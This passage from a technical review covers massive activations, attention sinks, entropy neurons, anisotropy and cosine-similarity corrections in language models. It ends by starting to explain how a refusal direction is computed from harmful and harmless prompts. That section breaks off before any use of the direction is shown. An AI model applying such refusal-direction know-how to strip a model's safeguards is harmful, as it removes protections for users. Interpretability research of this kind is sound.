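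Here s has length one and λₖ is a large constant set by the block's weights. If h has 4,096 coordinates and length 64, then s·h is 64 times the cosine between the two vectors. Its square is about 10 for a token with a cosine of 0.05 and 1,024 for one with a cosine of 0.5, so a tenfold increase in the cosine increases the output a hundredfold. The massive coordinates all share nearly the same s, which explains why they appear together and in almost fixed ratios.

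The first token lines up with s because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. Its attention output is a fixed linear function of its own vector, and in the early layers this function pushes almost any token towards s. Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary item in the first position of seven models, and in each model more than 98 per cent of the items developed massive activations. The exceptions were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training. Full stops and newlines can develop massive activations later in a text because they attend mostly to themselves in several early-layer heads, and so are processed much as a first token is.

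### From a large norm to an attention sink

An attention block runs several heads in parallel. Each head multiplies the current token's normalised activation by one matrix to get a query, and multiplies the activations of that token and all earlier tokens by another matrix to get their keys. Softmax turns the dot products of the query with every key into the head's attention weights. An attention sink is a token with little meaning, usually the first, that receives a large share of the attention weight.

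The heads receive normalised vectors, so the massive values are rescaled before reaching them. Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates, of which three are 1,000 and the rest are 1 or −1. Its norm is about 1,733, and RMSNorm with equal gains divides every coordinate by about 27 to reduce the norm to 64. The three large coordinates become 37 and the others shrink to 0.04 in size. The same step leaves an ordinary token unchanged if its coordinates are all 1 or −1. Normalisation thus removes nearly everything that distinguishes one first token from another. In Llama 2 7B, the cosines between tokens with massive activations came close to 1 after the block that produces those activations.

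The first token's vector is nearly constant across inputs, so its key is too. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other tokens, so the first token gets most of the weight on almost any input. This gives a head somewhere to put its weight when no earlier token is useful. In support of this explanation, attention sinks nearly disappeared when Sun and colleagues trained models with an explicit gate, computed from the current activation, that could turn down each head's output.

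### Sinks without massive activations

Sun and colleagues trained the gated model and many others from scratch, changing one aspect of the design or training at a time. All were Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, and most were trained on 100 billion tokens. The table shows some of the results. The sink ratio measures how widespread attention sinks are.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation value |
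|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Block outputs normalised as well as inputs | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| Outputs normalised, but inputs only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0 | 92 |
| RMSNorm replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |
| Gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4 | 186 |
| Training loss only from positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 38,470 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8 | 12,275 |

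Changing the normalisation cut the largest value by a factor of 7 to 41, while attention sinks remained common. Training only on predictions late in the text made the largest value ten times bigger and sinks much rarer. The size of a massive activation therefore poorly predicts how much attention the first token receives. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations and sinks usually occur together because of how current models normalise, and that neither is necessary for good predictions.

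Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, reached a similar result with existing models. LayerNorm divides each activation by its size. They replaced that size with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, and trained GPT-2 models further to adapt to the change. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm fell from about 3,600 to between 300 and 500, but the share of heads that gave the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention fell only from 55.3 to 45.3 per cent.

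### Disagreement over the trigger

Sun and colleagues' formula assumes that SiLU changes its input very little. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked this for the first token in six models by comparing SiLU's input and output vectors. In Llama 2 7B, the model that Sun and colleagues describe in most detail, the cosine between the vectors was 0.97 and the ratio of their norms was 0.81. The assumption fails badly in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the figures were 0.23 and 0.16, and in QwQ-32B, where they were 0.30 and 0.12.

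Mao and colleagues trace massive activations to one coordinate of the MLP block's normalised input. In Llama 3.2 1B this is coordinate 894, which in one example was 8.8 at the first token, while every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. To test its role, they fed the block random vectors in which they had moved the largest value to a chosen coordinate. The output contained massive activations when that coordinate was 894, but not when it was 0 or 1742. They found a corresponding coordinate in all six models, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters, although in three of them its value has to be strongly negative instead of positive.

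They also set coordinate 894 to various values at the first token of ten sentences and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. With the original value of 8.81, its average share was 0.89. The share stayed near 0.89 for all values down to −2.5, including zero, and dropped to about 0.46 at −7.5 and below. The attention sink therefore did not need a large positive value in this coordinate. A strongly negative value can suppress much of the sink, but this does not show that the coordinate controls it.

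In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) emphasise the role of the normalisation step before the MLP block in producing massive activations. In Qwen3-4B, these activations arise at layer 7. The gains of that layer's RMSNorm enlarge the first token far more than other tokens, because much of its content lies in coordinates with large gains. The MLP block then amplifies the result. Shi and colleagues report a single such layer in other model families too, but Sun and colleagues found that two early blocks contribute in Qwen2.5 7B.

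The accounts overlap, since all of them place the origin of massive activations in an early MLP block. Mao and colleagues also derive an output that grows with the square of the input, but without assuming that SiLU can be ignored. A single coordinate is also a direction, so their trigger could be a special case of the direction s. All the accounts have more difficulty with a model that Sun and colleagues trained without MLP blocks. Its largest value was 637, built up gradually over several layers, and its sink ratio was 73.9 per cent. An amplifying MLP block is the usual source of massive activations in the models tested, but models can develop them without one.

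### Clamping the massive coordinates

In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) tested whether massive activations cause attention sinks in trained models. In each of three models, he clamped the three largest massive coordinates throughout the stream, either to zero or to the layer's median. As a control, he did the same to three random coordinates.

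| Model | Attention to first token, before | Attention to first token, after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

Clamping removed the sink in Llama, and the attention that had gone to the first token spread over many tokens. Attention from each token to itself and to the token before it barely changed. The sink remained in GPT-2 and Pythia. Clamping random coordinates raised the loss by at most 0.18 in any model, and in Llama it left attention to the first token unchanged to three decimals.

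Li attributes the difference to architecture, since Llama uses RMSNorm and a different way of encoding token positions. This is plausible, and the GPT-2 result agrees with the small drop in sinks that Baroni and colleagues saw when the first token's norm collapsed. But the comparison includes only one model with RMSNorm, which is also about twenty times as large as the next largest model. Vardhan and Teja's contrast between norm and direction had a similar weakness.

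The rise in loss is more informative about behaviour. GPT-2's loss rose by 4.5, which multiplies its perplexity by about 90, although its sink was intact. The massive coordinates must therefore do something in GPT-2 besides attracting attention to the first token. Their other role is unclear, partly because the clamp was so strong. It covered the whole stream, so some of the damage may have come from tokens other than the first. The random coordinates held ordinary values, so clamping them removed very little of any activation. A control that removed an equally long part of the vector would show whether these three coordinates are special or whether any change of that size breaks the model. Li also used only eight text sequences.

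A milder intervention had a much smaller effect, in the opposite direction. Shi and colleagues masked some of the coordinates with large gains in the input to attention, which weakened the sinks without removing them. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 53.8 to 54.3 per cent on MMLU and from 86.7 to 87.5 per cent on a set of science questions. These gains suggest that weakening a model's sinks need not make it worse, though they hardly show that sinks are harmful.

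### How massive activations arise in training

Chance largely determines which coordinates become massive. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds, and the runs shared none of their top three coordinates, so a coordinate's number is meaningful only within one trained model. In the standard run, the top three were 357, 130 and 966, the same three that Li clamped. They became the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained so to the end.

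A large norm can be useful in training even though the next block never receives it. Many later tokens attend to a sink, so in training the sink collects gradients from all of them. During backpropagation, the normalisation step divides this combined gradient by the token's norm, so a large norm keeps corrections to the token small. McClendon and colleagues credit this explanation to a 2026 proposal by Chen and colleagues. They tested it by removing large coordinates one at a time. The gradient changed in inverse proportion to the norm of the whole vector, as predicted. Removing the largest coordinate had no special effect, because it changed the norm by only about 5 per cent.

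That test used a model with 51 million parameters, in which many coordinates are fairly large. In fully trained Pythia models, a few coordinates are far larger than the rest, and removing one of them could have a larger effect.

Weight decay limits how large the values get. When McClendon and colleagues continued training from a point near the peak, the median coordinate of the sink token kept growing without weight decay, but with it fell by 11 per cent, even at a constant learning rate. The peak of the largest coordinate was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay setting, so four times as much decay would roughly halve it. In Sun and colleagues' much larger model, turning off weight decay tripled the largest value and slightly worsened perplexity. A difference in massive activations between two models may therefore reflect a training setting and be unrelated to how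 the models behave.

Researchers often report the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median. McClendon and colleagues found that this ratio can keep rising while the largest coordinate shrinks, because the median shrinks faster.

### Neurons that lower confidence

The second effect of a large norm occurs after the last MLP block, where only the final normalisation and the unembedding vectors stand between the stream and the logits. A neuron in an MLP block is one of the numbers the block computes before its final matrix, and it adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined six neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, called entropy neurons. Their vectors were unusually long but changed all logits by nearly the same amount. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities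 unchanged, so this direct effect does not explain why training kept the vectors long despite weight decay.

The unembedding in GPT-2 Small computes 50,257 logits from 768 coordinates, but about a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no direct effect on any logit. Stolfo and colleagues found that the entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. This makes the final activation longer, so the last normalisation step divides it by a larger number and all the logits shrink towards one another.

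Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens whose logits differ by 4. The likelier token has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.98. Let the final activation have norm 100, and let a neuron add a vector of length 173 at right angles to it, in a direction that the unembedding ignores. By Pythagoras's theorem, the norm rises to 200. Normalisation then rescales the vector to a standard length, so the original part ends up half as long as it would have been without the neuron. The logit gap falls from 4 to 2, and the likelier token's probability falls to 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. The model still prefers the same token, but the odds drop from about 55 to 1 to about 7 to 1. As *INTRYGUE* (2026) notes, this works like raising the temperature, a setting that divides all logits by the same number before softmax.

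Confidence falls only when the extra length lies in directions that have no direct effect on the output. Doubling every coordinate would also raise the norm from 100 to 200, but the probability would stay at 0.98. The norm of the final activation is therefore an unreliable measure of confidence unless one also knows how much of the activation lies in those directions.

Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by replacing each neuron's value with its average over 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the change in loss twice, once letting the divisor in the final normalisation change and once holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results hardly differed. For the entropy neurons, fixing the divisor removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

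In GPT-2 Small, one of these neurons makes the model's predictions less confident. This slightly raises the loss when the prediction is correct and lowers it when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly gave "otherapy" a high probability after "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduced the loss. Repeated text usually makes a model very confident about the next word, and the neuron reduces this confidence too. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model sequences of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. When they stopped the neuron's activation from rising during the copy, the entropy of the output (how evenly the probabilities are spread) fell by up to 70 per cent. The rise in activation depended on attention heads that detect repetition.

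A model can also change its confidence through the logits themselves, without relying on the norm. Stolfo and colleagues describe other neurons that push the output towards or away from the overall word frequencies in the training data, which a model tends to fall back on when it is unsure.

### Later tests of entropy neurons

Baroni and colleagues provide an independent check with models that divide the final activation by a constant instead of using LayerNorm. Entropy neurons should have no effect in these models. The researchers replaced the values of the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. This raised the loss in the original model and had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

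That version was also overconfident. The average entropy of its output was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, and the average mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues think this increase is too large for the disabled neurons to explain fully, and suggest that the other blocks may have worked less well on inputs whose size now varied.

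Entropy neurons do not seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared the last layers of base and chat models and found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with similar weights. The neurons could still respond to different inputs after post-training, since the paper compared their weights, not how strongly they activate.

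It is also uncertain how far the result on repeated text extends. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) suggests that entropy neurons may help determine whether a model copies from its prompt or relies on what it learned in training. *INTRYGUE* notes that the evidence linking these neurons to copying came from exact or short repetitions, which are much simpler than a prompt containing retrieved documents. In all this work, "confidence" means the probability of the next token. A model can assign a high probability to each word of "I'm not sure", so these experiments provide little evidence about whether its answers sound confident.

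### Averages that include the first token

A very large norm at the first token is weak evidence about a prompt's content, since nearly any token in that position produces one, but it can distort averages over the whole prompt. If the first token has norm 3,600 and every other token has norm 400, the mean norm is 560 for a prompt of 20 tokens and 416 for one of 200. If the harmful requests in a test set happened to be shorter than the harmless ones, this effect alone would give them a higher mean norm, and a researcher could mistake prompt length for a sign of refusal.

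Averaging squared norms makes the problem worse. In the 20-token prompt, the first token accounts for 81 per cent of the total, so the average mostly reflects that token. The distortion also changes with depth. Massive activations in Llama 2 7B appear in the second layer and disappear in the second-to-last, so an average over all tokens would jump and later drop even if the ordinary tokens' norms grew smoothly.

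Reporting the first token separately avoids most of this, but it isn't always enough, because delimiters can also carry massive activations, and McClendon and colleagues found that the sink's position varied between training runs. A safer procedure is to plot the norm of every token at the chosen layer and report all the outliers separately. The coordinates that carry massive activations can also dominate cosines, even though cosines divide out the norms.

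## What a cosine between two activations can and cannot show

Although a cosine divides out the norms, it is informative only when compared with the baseline cosine between activations from unrelated text. That baseline may be 0.5 in one model and 0.99 in another, whereas 0.1 would be large for two random directions in the same number of dimensions. Researchers disagree about how best to correct for the baseline, and some doubt that the ordinary dot product is the right starting point.

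### The baseline for random directions

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. The mean is 0 because positive and negative values are equally likely. To find the standard deviation, we can rotate the coordinate system so that one direction lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the other direction's unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. Fewer than one in a billion random pairs would have a cosine at least 0.1 from zero, which is more than six standard deviations.

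Real activations depart from this baseline partly because most of their variance lies in relatively few directions. This makes large cosines of either sign more common, as they would be in a space with fewer dimensions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that the vectors single layers of a Llama model add to its 4,096-coordinate stream cluster in roughly 500 to 800 dimensions. The cosine between the vectors added by adjacent layers on different tokens averaged −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033, twice the theoretical value. With that spread, a cosine of 0.1 is only three standard deviations from zero.

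Activations also share a large mean, which shifts all their cosines upwards. Each activation is the mean plus a part of its own. If these individual parts are unrelated to one another and to the mean, then

cos(x, y) ≈ m² / (m² + s²)

where m is the norm of the mean and s the typical norm of an individual part. A mean three times as long as the individual parts gives two unrelated activations a cosine of 0.9.

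### Anisotropy and the coordinates behind it

In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh defined the anisotropy of a layer as the expected cosine between the activations of two randomly chosen tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, estimate it by averaging over n random pairs:

A = (1/n) Σ cos(x, y)

They then split each cosine by coordinate. Coordinate i contributes xᵢyᵢ/(‖x‖ ‖y‖), and these contributions add up to the cosine. The table shows the result for 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in four models of that period, all with 768 coordinates and 12 layers.

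| Model and layer | Anisotropy | Share from the largest coordinate (%) | Share from the three largest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3 | 97.2 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4 | 88.9 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3 | 94.5 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6 | 99.7 |

In the models Timkey and van Schijndel tested, anisotropy comes from a handful of coordinates, which they call rogue dimensions. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Removing five coordinates per layer brought anisotropy down to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model.

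Suppose two activations have 100 ordinary coordinates, each 1 or −1, with a dot product of zero, and one further coordinate that is 30 in both. The full dot product is 900 and each norm is √1000, so the cosine is 0.9. Without the large coordinate, the cosine is 0. If the ordinary coordinates had a cosine of 0.5 instead, the full cosine would be 950/1000, or 0.95. A rise in the full cosine from 0.90 to 0.95 can therefore mean that the ordinary coordinates have gone from unrelated to quite similar.

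A large coordinate that never changes raises every cosine but hardly affects which pairs score highest, whereas one that varies between tokens can decide the order. To find out which was happening, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinates, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. With one coordinate removed, the new cosines explained only 4.6 per cent of the variation in BERT's layer 11 and 2.8 per cent in XLNet's last layer. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82 per cent with one coordinate removed and 23 per cent with three removed. Rankings of similar pairs in those layers therefore depended mainly on one to three coordinates.

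Like massive activations, the rogue coordinates respond strongly to full stops and to a token's position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of two texts have an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere, so a high cosine may mean only that both tokens came first in their texts.

The coordinates that dominate the cosine need not matter much to the model's output. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet, and zeroing those that contributed most of the cosine barely changed the predictions. Li ruined GPT-2's predictions by clamping three massive coordinates, but this doesn't contradict their result, because Li clamped them throughout the stream, which also changed the size of everything else after normalisation. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one coordinate in one layer after normalisation, so the rest kept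 its usual size. Their result shows that a coordinate's share of the cosine is a poor guide to its importance, but it doesn't show that these coordinates are useless.

### Why activations share a direction

An early explanation for anisotropy was that training keeps pushing the vectors of rare and unused tokens in the same direction, which makes the whole set of vectors drift. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested this in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* using models that process characters or bytes, which have few or no rare tokens. These models were anisotropic too, and the ones that worked purely with characters or bytes seemed to be more so. Speech models, which process no written words, had an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most image networks built on convolutions instead of attention had low average cosines.

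Godey and colleagues then studied attention in an untrained transformer block by adding the same vector to all its inputs and varying that vector's length. The average cosine between outputs was always slightly higher than between inputs, and a longer shared vector made attention concentrate on fewer tokens. They also followed a BERT model through training. The average query and average key of a head drifted along the same line, in the same or opposite directions, which made their dot products larger and attention more selective. On this account, anisotropy arises because training favours selective attention.

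"Inherent" is too strong for this evidence. Two of the image transformers that Godey and colleagues tested had low average cosines, and the training history comes from a single kind of language model. Extreme anisotropy can also arise without attention. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. The final states for ten unrelated sentences had an average cosine of 0.9999, though these states are not residual-stream activations. When each sentence was instead represented by the average of its token outputs, the same network gave an average cosine of 0.453, so the choice of vector mattered more than the choice of model.

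### Measurements on newer models

Anisotropy persists in newer models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured it in 21 base models and found that the average cosine between random pairs was between 0.86 and 0.99 at the layers they compared. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, also measured it in models trained on code. The lower values in the table come from Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, who compared 19 models that turn sentences into vectors.

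| Model | Vectors compared | Average cosine of random pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Activations at one layer | 0.99 | Holmström and colleagues |
| SmolLM3-3B | Activations at one layer | 0.99 | Holmström and colleagues |
| CodeLlama-7B | Averages over a program's tokens | 0.74 to 0.97, by layer | Diera and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Averages over a program's tokens | 0.84 to 0.95, by layer | Diera and colleagues |
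| Qwen2.5-7B | Last token of a sentence | 0.57 | Parupudi |
| Mistral-7B | Last token of a sentence | 0.47 | Parupudi |

The cosines in the table can't be used to rank the models, because the studies used different texts, layers and vectors. Averaging over tokens can by itself produce a large gap. If each token's activation is the sum of a shared mean and an unrelated individual part of equal length, single tokens have an average cosine of 0.5. Averaging 20 tokens keeps the mean but shrinks the individual part by a factor of √20, which raises the cosine to 1/(1 + 1/20), or about 0.95. The average cosine also varies by layer. In the Llama models that *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) examined, it jumped at the second layer, fell again, stayed fairly stable through the middle of the network and rose towards the end.

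Anisotropy can hide information that the activations contain. At the layers of Qwen3-8B where languages seemed most mixed, two directions held 98 per cent of the variance. Holmström and colleagues trained linear probes to identify which of ten languages a text was in. The probes did no better than chance when they used only the high-variance directions, but were 96 to 99 per cent accurate when they used only the remaining ones. A measure that depends mostly on high-variance directions would therefore wrongly suggest that the model had stopped distinguishing languages at these layers.

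None of this is evidence that anisotropy harms the models. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were among the most anisotropic families and also the best at applying what they had learned in English to other languages.

### Correcting for anisotropy

The simplest remedy is centring, which means subtracting the average activation from each activation. In the example with the shared coordinate of 30, this sets that coordinate to zero and lowers the cosine from 0.9 to 0. Centring assumes that whatever all the activations share is irrelevant, and it makes the result depend on which activations are averaged. Centring two groups of equal size on their joint average always gives the group averages a cosine of −1, as with the two vectors in the first section. With k groups of equal size whose centred averages have the same length, the cosines between those averages have a mean of −1/(k − 1). In a comparison of 11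 programming languages, like the one by Diera and colleagues, the neutral value would then be −0.1 instead of 0.

Subtracting the mean does not help when a coordinate varies a lot. Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three coordinates still drove the differences between cosines in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet after centring. Standardising solves this by also dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. They tested several corrections by comparing the models' similarity scores with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. Standardising worked best, improving agreement in all layers except BERT's early ones. Scores from late layers then matched the human ratings about as well as scores from middle layers did, so the apparent loss of word meaning with depth was largely an artefact of the cosine.

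Standardising gives every coordinate equal weight, even one that hardly varies and may contain mostly noise. Dividing by that coordinate's small standard deviation enlarges the noise. The resulting cosine also depends on the coordinate system, whereas an ordinary cosine stays the same when the whole space rotates.

One can instead remove the top principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Parupudi tested this against labels for how closely two sentences match in meaning. In nine models whose variance was concentrated in a few coordinates, removing the top ten directions raised the rank correlation between cosines and labels from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions from these models changed little, so the gain came from removing the top directions in particular. In ten models with more evenly spread variance, removing the top ten lowered the correlation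 by 0.014, because those directions held useful information. The number of directions to remove is also a guess, and Timkey and van Schijndel found no number that helped much for GPT-2's last layer.

Whitening goes further and gives every direction the same variance. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together, whitening subtracts the mean and multiplies the result by Σ^(−1/2). Unlike standardising, it also removes correlations between coordinates. This requires a good estimate of Σ, which has about 8.4 million separate entries for a model with 4,096 coordinates. With few samples, whitening removes the differences in similarity that the cosines are meant to measure. If a researcher whitens 256 distinct prompts using only their own covariance, ignoring directions in which they don't vary, every pair will in general have a cosine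 of exactly −1/255, whatever the texts contain.

Rank measures change the comparison without changing the activations. Spearman correlation replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector, then correlates the ranks, so a coordinate of 30 counts only as the largest. If the ordinary coordinates in the example are half 1 and half −1 in each vector, the rank correlation is about 0.04, close to the cosine of 0 without the large coordinate. In Parupudi's concentrated models, Spearman correlation between sentence vectors agreed with the labels better than cosine did, by 0.053 on average. In the evenly spread models, it made no difference.

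The size of the gain correlated strongly with the largest coordinate's share of total variance (rank correlation 0.86), which a researcher can compute before choosing a measure. However, rank measures discard how far apart two coordinates are, and their results depend on the coordinate system. Parupudi also tested them only on sentence vectors, not on single-token activations inside a chat model.

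All these corrections use only the activations. With labelled examples, one can also learn which coordinates to weight. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) trained a linear model on the differences between the vectors of paired measurement expressions. Agreement with the correct similarities, on a scale where 100 is perfect, rose from 33.4 with cosine to 36.4 over all the models, and from 35.7 to 48.1 in the model with the largest gain reported. The vectors therefore contained some information that had little influence on the cosine. A learned weighting is close to a probe and, like a probe, needs testing on new data.

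### Whether the ordinary dot product is the right one

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises a more basic objection to cosine than anisotropy, which the corrections treat as a distortion of an otherwise sound measure. The paper studies linear recommender models, which give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two. For example, two items with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every item by 3 and dividing that of every user by 3 leaves all predictions unchanged, but the two items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises to 0.8.

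The penalty on large values determines whether training fixes the scale. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item matrices, any such rescaling is an equally good solution. Steck and colleagues show that in the full-size version of the model, one of these rescalings makes the cosine between every pair of different items zero. If the penalty applies to the two matrices separately, as weight decay does, the solution is unique apart from rotations. Rotations don't change cosines, so the cosines are unique too, though Steck and colleagues stress that they need not be meaningful.

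A language model has the same freedom at its output. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the probabilities stay the same if one multiplies the final activations by an invertible matrix and adjusts the unembedding vectors to compensate. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) concludes that researchers should prefer measures that such a change does not affect, which rules out cosines.

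This objection may apply less to activations inside the network. RMSNorm divides by the Euclidean norm, so stretching one coordinate of the stream would change every block's input. Rotations change neither that norm nor cosines. Normalisation and weight decay therefore restrict the freedom to rescale coordinates that makes cosines arbitrary in the recommender models. Steck and colleagues suggest that layer normalisation may help, but they expect deep models to have similar or worse problems because the regularisation penalties can differ between layers.

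The cosine between two activations has a definite value, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. No block computes the plain dot product of two activations. Attention heads compare queries with keys, and the matrices that produce these differ from head to head, so two activations with a high cosine may produce very different queries or keys in one head and almost identical ones in another.

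In 2024 Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed replacing the ordinary dot product with a "causal inner product". They start from concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and whether it refers to a man or a woman, and choose a product that puts the directions for such concepts at right angles. As *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) sets out, the product of two directions u and v in the space of unembedding vectors is

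⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

where Σ is now the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. This is the same as whitening both directions with Σ^(−1/2) and taking the ordinary dot product. If there are two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1, the directions (2, 1) and (2, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.6. Their causal inner product is 4/4 − 1/1, or 0.

For activations, the formula uses Σ instead of its inverse. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives the length of an activation vector x in this geometry as √(xᵀ Σ x). Ignoring the final normalisation, this length is the standard deviation, over the vocabulary, of the logit changes that adding x would cause, and the cosine between two vectors is the correlation between their effects on the logits. The cosine therefore has a clear meaning in the last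 layer, but it is less suitable for earlier layers, where a vector acts largely through later blocks. This geometry would also give almost no weight to what entropy neurons write, even though their output changes the model's confidence.

Tests of the causal inner product have given mixed results. In its favour, *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (networks that rebuild a vector from a few learned directions) on unembedding vectors and found that, without whitening, the learned directions had no coherent meaning. This judgement rests on inspecting examples, and the training method may need whitened data for reasons unrelated to how the model represents concepts.

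Other work finds that the ordinary dot product is adequate. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) accepts that training does not single it out, but reports that unrelated concepts are nearly orthogonal under it in LLaMA-2. The paper argues that training pushes the dot product between activation and unembedding vectors to be large when they represent the same concept and small when they represent different ones. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested an alignment method that uses whitening, across 17 models and four language pairs, and found no added benefit from the whitening (p = 0.95).

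Park and colleagues originally supported the causal product by reporting that the step from a general concept to a more specific one is roughly at right angles to the general concept. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) weakens this evidence by reproducing the pattern with a model built only from how often words occur together. That paper's broader findings about Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors held with and without whitening. The right angles may therefore reflect word statistics, and they do not show that any particular dot product is correct.

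Much of this evidence concerns unembedding vectors and is of little help in interpreting activations in the middle of a network. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that competing claims about concepts as directions differ in which representations they treat as the same. Cosines are a legitimate measure if two activation spaces count as the same only when a rotation connects them, but not if any invertible linear map is allowed.

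### Comparison values for a reported cosine

Interpreting a cosine between two activations requires at least the average and spread of cosines for random pairs from the same model, layer and token positions, after the same centring or averaging. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting this average together with the number of directions needed to cover 98 per cent of the variance. If random pairs average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a cosine of 0.92 is unremarkable, even though it would look far too high to be chance if compared with the theoretical standard deviation of 0.016 around zero.

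It also helps to know how high the cosine gets for pairs known to be alike. In GPT-2's late layers, two uses of the same word appeared no more similar than two random tokens until Timkey and van Schijndel removed five coordinates. The raw cosine in those layers therefore can't support the claim that two activations differ in meaning.

The random pairs should match the pairs of interest in other respects too. Text length was a serious confound for Diera and colleagues. In some layers of Qwen2.5-Coder, the average length of programs in a language almost fully predicted how close that language seemed to English descriptions (rank correlation up to 0.96 in absolute value), so they restricted the comparison to programs of 200 to 800 characters. Word frequency has a smaller effect. In a regression in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022), the cosine between two uses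 of a word in the same sense fell by about 0.01 each time the word's frequency doubled, or about 0.1 for a word a thousand times as common.

The baseline for a cosine between an activation and a fixed direction is the average cosine of unrelated activations with that direction. This average can be far from zero if the activations' shared mean has a component along the direction. Directions computed from data need their own baseline. In six models, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared difference-in-means directions with 500 random permutations each, and the 95th percentile of the permuted cosines was between 0.30 and 0.50. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the 95th percentile would be 0.026.

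## The refusal direction and how projections onto it are read

Researchers compute a refusal direction from a model's activations on requests it should refuse and requests it should answer. They then compute the projection of a new activation onto that direction, or the cosine between the two. The result depends on the prompts, layer and token position used to compute the direction, so "the projection onto the refusal direction" may refer to different quantities in two papers about the same model.

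### From two sets of instructions to one direction

Arditi and colleagues started with 128 harmful instructions from three published collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They recorded the activations at the chat-template tokens between the instruction and the reply. These tokens are the same in every prompt, so any difference in their activations comes from the instruction, whose content reaches them through attention.

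They then computed the difference in means, harmful minus harmless, for each layer and template position. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the instruction, which gives 160 candidate vectors.

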